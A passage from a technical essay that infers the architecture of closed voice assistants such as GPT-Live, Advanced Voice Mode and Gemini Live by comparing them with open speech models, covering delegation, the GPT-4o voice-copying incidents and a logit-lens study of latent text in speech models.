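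An outsider could learn more about GPT-Live's streams from a silent call, because OpenAI reports the elapsed seconds and the share of the context that is full during a session. If GPT-Live used one position for every 80 milliseconds, as Moshi's backbone does, a silent call would take almost three hours to fill the 128,000-token context. If each of Moshi's 17 tokens per frame had its own position, the context would fill in ten minutes. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because OpenAI may count tokens in units that don't match the model's steps.

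For now, Moshi is a good guide to how GPT-Live takes part in a conversation, but not to how it encodes sound. MoshiRAG is a somewhat closer match for the whole system, since it adds delegation.

### Delegation compared with the Thinker and Talker

GPT-Live separates talking from hard thinking differently than Qwen2.5-Omni does with its Talker and Thinker. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Thinker writes every reply and the Talker only turns it into speech. GPT-Live's voice model hears the user, chooses its own words and can answer a greeting without the backend.

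The parts are also connected differently. Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker receives each text token together with the Thinker's hidden state, and it has to say what the Thinker wrote. In OpenAI's API example, the backend's answer goes back to GPT-Live as plain text, which OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase. If the backend returns "Last departure 23:50, platform 4", GPT-Live might say, "You've got time, it leaves at ten to midnight."

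GPT-Live passes even less to the backend. If developers run their own backend, the message that announces a delegation contains an identifier and a time but not the question, so their program has to work out the question from the transcripts. GPT-Live doesn't automatically forward the audio either. For tasks that depend on sound, such as recognising an answering machine, OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the call to a separate Realtime model. Images go to a backend that can process them and returns a text description.

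Developers can also choose a backend from another company. That makes a hidden-state connection very unlikely in the API, because a network must be trained to use another network's hidden states, whereas any language model can take text as input.

The contrast is less certain for ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls both models and could connect them more closely. A text connection also isn't enough to distinguish the two designs, because the Talker in the later Qwen3-Omni no longer receives hidden states for text. The designs differ more reliably in which part chooses the spoken words. OpenAI describes GPT-Live's voice model as a single model, but it could still contain a thinker and a talker.

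### Advanced Voice Mode: several turn-based designs fit

Advanced Voice Mode is more like Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio than like Moshi, because a separate detector started each reply. It's harder to say whether it is closer to Qwen2.5-Omni or to Kimi-Audio.

Kimi-Audio looks like the better match for GPT-4o at first, because it has a turn detector on the server and a single language model that produces text and audio together, as GPT-4o probably did. GPT-4o's billing also suggests that its incoming and outgoing audio take different forms, but this is true of both Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

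However, Kimi-Audio's way of producing sound is a poor fit for the incidents in which GPT-4o copied a user's voice. Its tokens mostly carry speech sounds, and Moonshot fine-tuned the detokenizer on a single actor's voice, so the released model has little means of reproducing a stranger's. The tokens of Mimi, Moshi's codec, do carry the speaker's voice, so GPT-4o may produce sound the way Moshi does, even though it handles turn-taking differently. This combination can work, since Qwen3-Omni takes turns and appears to use Mimi.

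Qwen2.5-Omni's design could also explain the copied voice. Its Talker shares the Thinker's record of the conversation, so traces of the user's voice could reach it, though the decoder would have to be able to produce an unfamiliar voice. A modified Kimi-Audio could explain the copying too, if its detokenizer took a voice sample from the context.

This attempt to narrow down the design relies on a rare fault and some billing figures, and either could be misleading. The evidence supports only a turn-based speech-to-speech model that probably generated text with its speech, and all of these designs fit that description.

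### Gemini Live and the Qwen models

Gemini Live has most in common with Alibaba's models. Like them, it relies on a turn detector outside the model and can encode a question while the user is still asking it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is based on Gemini 3 Pro, which is a mixture-of-experts model like Qwen3-Omni's Thinker.

Google counts about 25 tokens for each second of live audio, and Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder produces 25 vectors a second. I think this match is only weak evidence of a similar design. Both rates correspond to one unit every 40 milliseconds, a convenient interval that two teams could easily choose independently, and Google's figure is a counting rate that may differ from its encoder's rate.

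The comparison is much weaker for output. Google's developer page, *Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, calls the model "audio-to-audio", which would fit a thinker-talker design, a single network with two output heads as in Kimi-Audio, or a model that generates no text for its spoken words. Google hasn't disclosed anything that distinguishes between these.

The match would also fail if Gemini 3.1 Flash Live were full-duplex. AI Engineer (2026), the website that published Thor Schaeff's talk, describes it that way, but the Live API's handling of silences and interruptions makes full-duplex operation unlikely, at least for the API.

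The comparison may differ for Extended Thinking, the version of Gemini 3.8 now in the app. It would be closer to GPT-Live if a separate model does its background reasoning, and closer to Qwen3.8-Omni if one model does everything.

### Published guesses about GPT-4o's audio

Some outsiders guessed at GPT-4o's design before OpenAI had explained much about it. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Proposed explanation for GPT-4o copying user's voice*, repeated a suggestion that had come up in several places. Older GPT models sometimes continued a role-play by writing the user's lines as well as their own. If GPT-4o handled audio as tokens, it could make the same mistake in speech by predicting the user's next turn, and the most likely tokens for that turn would sound like the user.

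OpenAI's disclosures support most of this reasoning, since GPT-4o is autoregressive and malformed turns could plausibly have made it mispredict who should speak next. The guess that GPT-4o doesn't work from a transcript has also held up, because OpenAI later documented that a separate recogniser produces the user's transcript.

The forum post also treats the user's audio and the model's audio as the same kind of token. OpenAI has never confirmed that, and the different billing rates are slight evidence against it. The explanation doesn't depend on this assumption, because GPT-4o could already take its voice from a recorded sample, however the model represented the recording.

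Ji and colleagues lacked the same information when they surveyed spoken dialogue models in November 2024, so they based their list of what these models can do partly on the demonstrations and interfaces of systems such as GPT-4o and Moshi. They classed a system as end-to-end if its core language model can directly understand and generate speech representations, and as a cascade otherwise. They discussed GPT-4o alongside Moshi as a leading example of recent progress. OpenAI's later statements support the idea that GPT-4o took in and produced audio within one model.

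The survey by Ji and colleagues also associates the new generation of models with simultaneous listening and speaking. This was true of Moshi but not of Advanced Voice Mode, as OpenAI's 2026 posts confirmed. The survey describes end-to-end models as not relying on text as the central intermediary. GPT-4o's usage reports don't contradict this, but they suggest that text still played a part in its spoken replies.

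Simon Willison guessed that GPT-4o could produce almost any voice, but the evidence for this is only indirect. Developers can now create custom voices for GPT-Live, a later OpenAI system, from a written description or an approved recording, but GPT-4o may have been more limited. OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check guesses about GPT-4o's codec.

### Which findings about open models could carry over

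Researchers can examine the internals of an open voice model. Whether a finding also applies to a closed model depends on which part of the design produced it.

Findings about text are the most likely to apply to the closed assistants. In Moshi, generating text alongside speech roughly tripled the accuracy of answers to factual questions. GPT-4o and GPT-Live probably generate such text, so they may benefit too. Results about the timing of that text, such as FLM-Audio's advantage from writing whole sentences, are harder to apply to these models because OpenAI hasn't disclosed when they generate it.

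A speech model can also use text internally without producing any. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models of about 3 billion parameters that had learned from sentences with some words as text and others as speech tokens. Nobody had trained these models to transcribe speech. The researchers looked for words in the middle layers with a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state:

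$$p^{(\ell)}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)_x$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that normally produces the model's output scores, and $p^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ if the model stopped at that layer.

In one model, speech tokens dominated the first two or so layers, text tokens dominated up to about layer 25, and speech tokens returned in the last few. For 62% of the spoken words in short factual prompts and 72% in natural recordings, the written word was among the ten likeliest tokens at some point. When the model heard "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" could be read from its hidden states, although nobody had said it. Two other methods of reading the hidden states gave similar results. Models with more of this internal transcription tended to answer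 more factual questions correctly when tested in speech.

Sternberg and colleagues then trained versions of one model that differed in their starting weights and data. The table shows how often the logit lens recovered the current word.

| Starting weights | Training data | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed in a sentence | 3.8% |
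| Text model | One third mixed sentences | 48.8% |
| Text model | Two thirds mixed sentences | 49.1% |
| Text model | Five sixths mixed sentences | 2.7% |
| Random | Speech and text, never mixed in a sentence | 5.8% |
| Random | One third mixed sentences | 2.2% |

The effect therefore needs both a text model to start from and a suitable share of mixed sentences. OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-4o across text, vision and audio is consistent with every row except the first. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is based on a model that already produced text, so it probably meets the first condition, but Google hasn't disclosed whether it used mixed sentences. Large commercial models may well have an internal transcript of this kind, but these results don't establish that, and the models in the study were much smaller than any leading assistant is likely to be.

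Interpretability research on speech models is at an early stage, even for open models. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes it as underexplored compared with work on text models, and says that how much models share mechanisms between text and speech is unexplored.

Findings about a codec's layers, such as where MiMo-Audio loses the frustration in a voice, can't yet be applied to any of the three assistants, because each might have one codebook, many, or none on the input side. Someone who wanted to detect or remove emotion in GPT-Live's tokens, for example, wouldn't know where to look.

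Results about the hidden representations that pass between parts of a system apply narrowly, even among Alibaba's own models. A study of how Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker uses the Thinker's hidden states for text might not apply to Qwen3-Omni, which no longer has that connection. It also wouldn't apply to the link between GPT-Live and a developer's backend, where the models pass text that developers can read and remove parts of before GPT-Live receives it. Because GPT-Live paraphrases this text, a developer who checks only the text could miss a problem in what GPT-Live says.

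Turn-taking inside the model is relevant to GPT-Live but probably not to Advanced Voice Mode or Gemini Live. PersonaPlex has much better timing than Moshi, with the same network but different training, so GPT-Live's good timing may also be due in large part to its training data. That lesson doesn't depend on the codec. Moshi's collapse in long conversations is more specific to how it manages memory.

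No published study seems to have derived a prediction from a mechanism found inside an open speech model and tested that prediction on one of these three assistants. The nearest studies, by Billa and by Luo and colleagues, examined the internals of open models but could examine only the outputs of the closed ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The long-conversation test by Kim and colleagues would be a good first test because it needs only recordings and an hour with the assistant. If their explanation of Moshi's collapse is right, GPT-Live's replacement instances should keep it from producing gibberish during that hour. A breakdown just after a replacement would suggest that the shortened history was the cause, while one long before the context was full would suggest a cause that the work on Moshi hasn't identified.
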